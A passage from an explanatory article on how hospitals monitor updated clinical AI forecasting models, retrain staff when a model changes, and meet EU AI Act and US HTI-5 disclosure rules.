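Hospitals don't always know when a model has been updated. In a paper on AI graders of clinical notes, Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a vendor's update creates a new version even when the product name stays the same, and they suggest re-scoring a fixed set of cases to detect such changes. An analyst can do the same with a forecasting model by running the stored data for the ten example patients and a few hundred others through the live model once a month. If the forecast on one card has gone from 62% to 41% on the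 same data, the model has changed.

To find changes in patients or practice, the analyst compares the recent record with the one on the cards. This is hard when the numbers are small. If the unit has 40 dialysis alarms a month and 30% are correct on average, the number of correct alarms will be between 7 and 18 in about 96% of months, varying by chance alone. An analyst who raised a concern whenever the count left that range would have a 38% chance of raising at least one false concern in a year, and a higher chance if a few unstable patients cause many of the alarms. Waiting until the count is above the range, or below it, for two months in a row prevents most false concerns but delays the response to a real change.

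| What has changed | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| New version, threshold or source of data | Runs the new version silently, counts new errors by subgroup and prepares a new summary before switching |
| The stored patients get different forecasts | Asks the vendor why, and treats the model as a new version until it has an answer |
| A subgroup's record is outside its expected range for two months | Checks the data and recent treatment, then replaces that subgroup's cards if the change is real |
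| New ward, treatment protocol or monitor | Reviews the record after three months |
| Nothing for a year | Rechecks the figures and puts a new date on the cards |

Two people should sign off on each summary: an analyst, who confirms the figures, and a senior clinician from the unit, who confirms that the lessons make sense in patient care. The privacy office should check any new cards. Harris and colleagues compare this work to a hospital pharmacy's and expect hospitals to need specialist staff for it. A small hospital could start by naming one person with the authority to withdraw a summary.

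Abou Mrad's team also recommends that the hospital decide before an update what would make it go back to the old version. For the blood-pressure model, it might go back if the new version missed a set number of severe drops in surgical patients' blood pressure during the first month.

### Withdrawing an old lesson

If the hospital simply issues new cards, clinicians may remember both lessons, or only the first. The notice should name the old lesson and withdraw it. For example:

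"The model on your monitors changed on 1 March. In October we taught you that just over half of its alarms in patients who are not on dialysis are correct. This is no longer true. In our test of the new version, 36 of 120 such alarms were correct. Examine these patients before you treat them."

The notice works best with one card that shows staff what has changed by giving both versions' forecasts for a single past patient. Someone should collect the old pocket cards, mention the change at each handover for a week, and keep a list of who has seen the notice. Otherwise, staff who were on leave or come from an agency will still rely on what they learned about the old version. Over the next month, the analyst can check whether staff respond differently to the affected alarms. If they don't, staff need a short session with new cases. No direct evidence supports these steps, but Bansal's experiment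 gives a good reason to act before clinicians discover the change from their own errors.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to disclose much of what a summary needs. Under *Article 13*, on the European Commission's website, the instructions for use must give the system's expected accuracy, the circumstances known to affect it and, "when appropriate", its performance on specific groups of people. They must also describe any changes the vendor planned at the time of the first assessment, and the maintenance the system needs, including software updates.

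*Article 14*, on the same website, covers human oversight and mentions automation bias by name. Vendors must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. The article does not set any test of whether this awareness changes decisions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between vendors and the organisations that use their systems.

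*Article 26*, also on the Commission's website, gives hospitals their own duties. The May 2026 version, which predates the latest amendments, requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital that updates its summary once a year would need to keep the logs longer.

None of these three articles applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Medical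 devices belong to the second group, so the articles will probably apply to a blood-pressure model from 2028. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that simple devices which manufacturers certify themselves are not classed as high-risk, and that the Commission may waive requirements that medical-device law already imposes. The Act's provisions on AI literacy, which concern how well staff understand the AI they use, have applied since February 2025.

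### What American rules require

The United States is moving in the opposite direction, with a plan to abolish a disclosure requirement for predictive tools. Since January 2025, federally certified electronic record software has had to give its users 31 facts about any predictive tool it supplies. These include the tool's purpose, its known risks, the data it learned from, its performance and how its developer will monitor it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label in a letter about the plan.

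The federal health technology office finalised that plan in October 2026 in a rule known as HTI-5. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule eliminates the disclosures, which the industry calls model cards. According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027, so the old requirement is still formally in force in early December 2026. HTI-5 covers the certification of record software, while separate American rules cover medical devices and discrimination in health care.

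Once HTI-5 takes effect, an American hospital will have to obtain this information through its contracts. It can ask the vendor for performance by subgroup, advance notice of every update, and access to the new version for a silent run. *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, a free template from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, was written for the 31 facts and could serve as a checklist.
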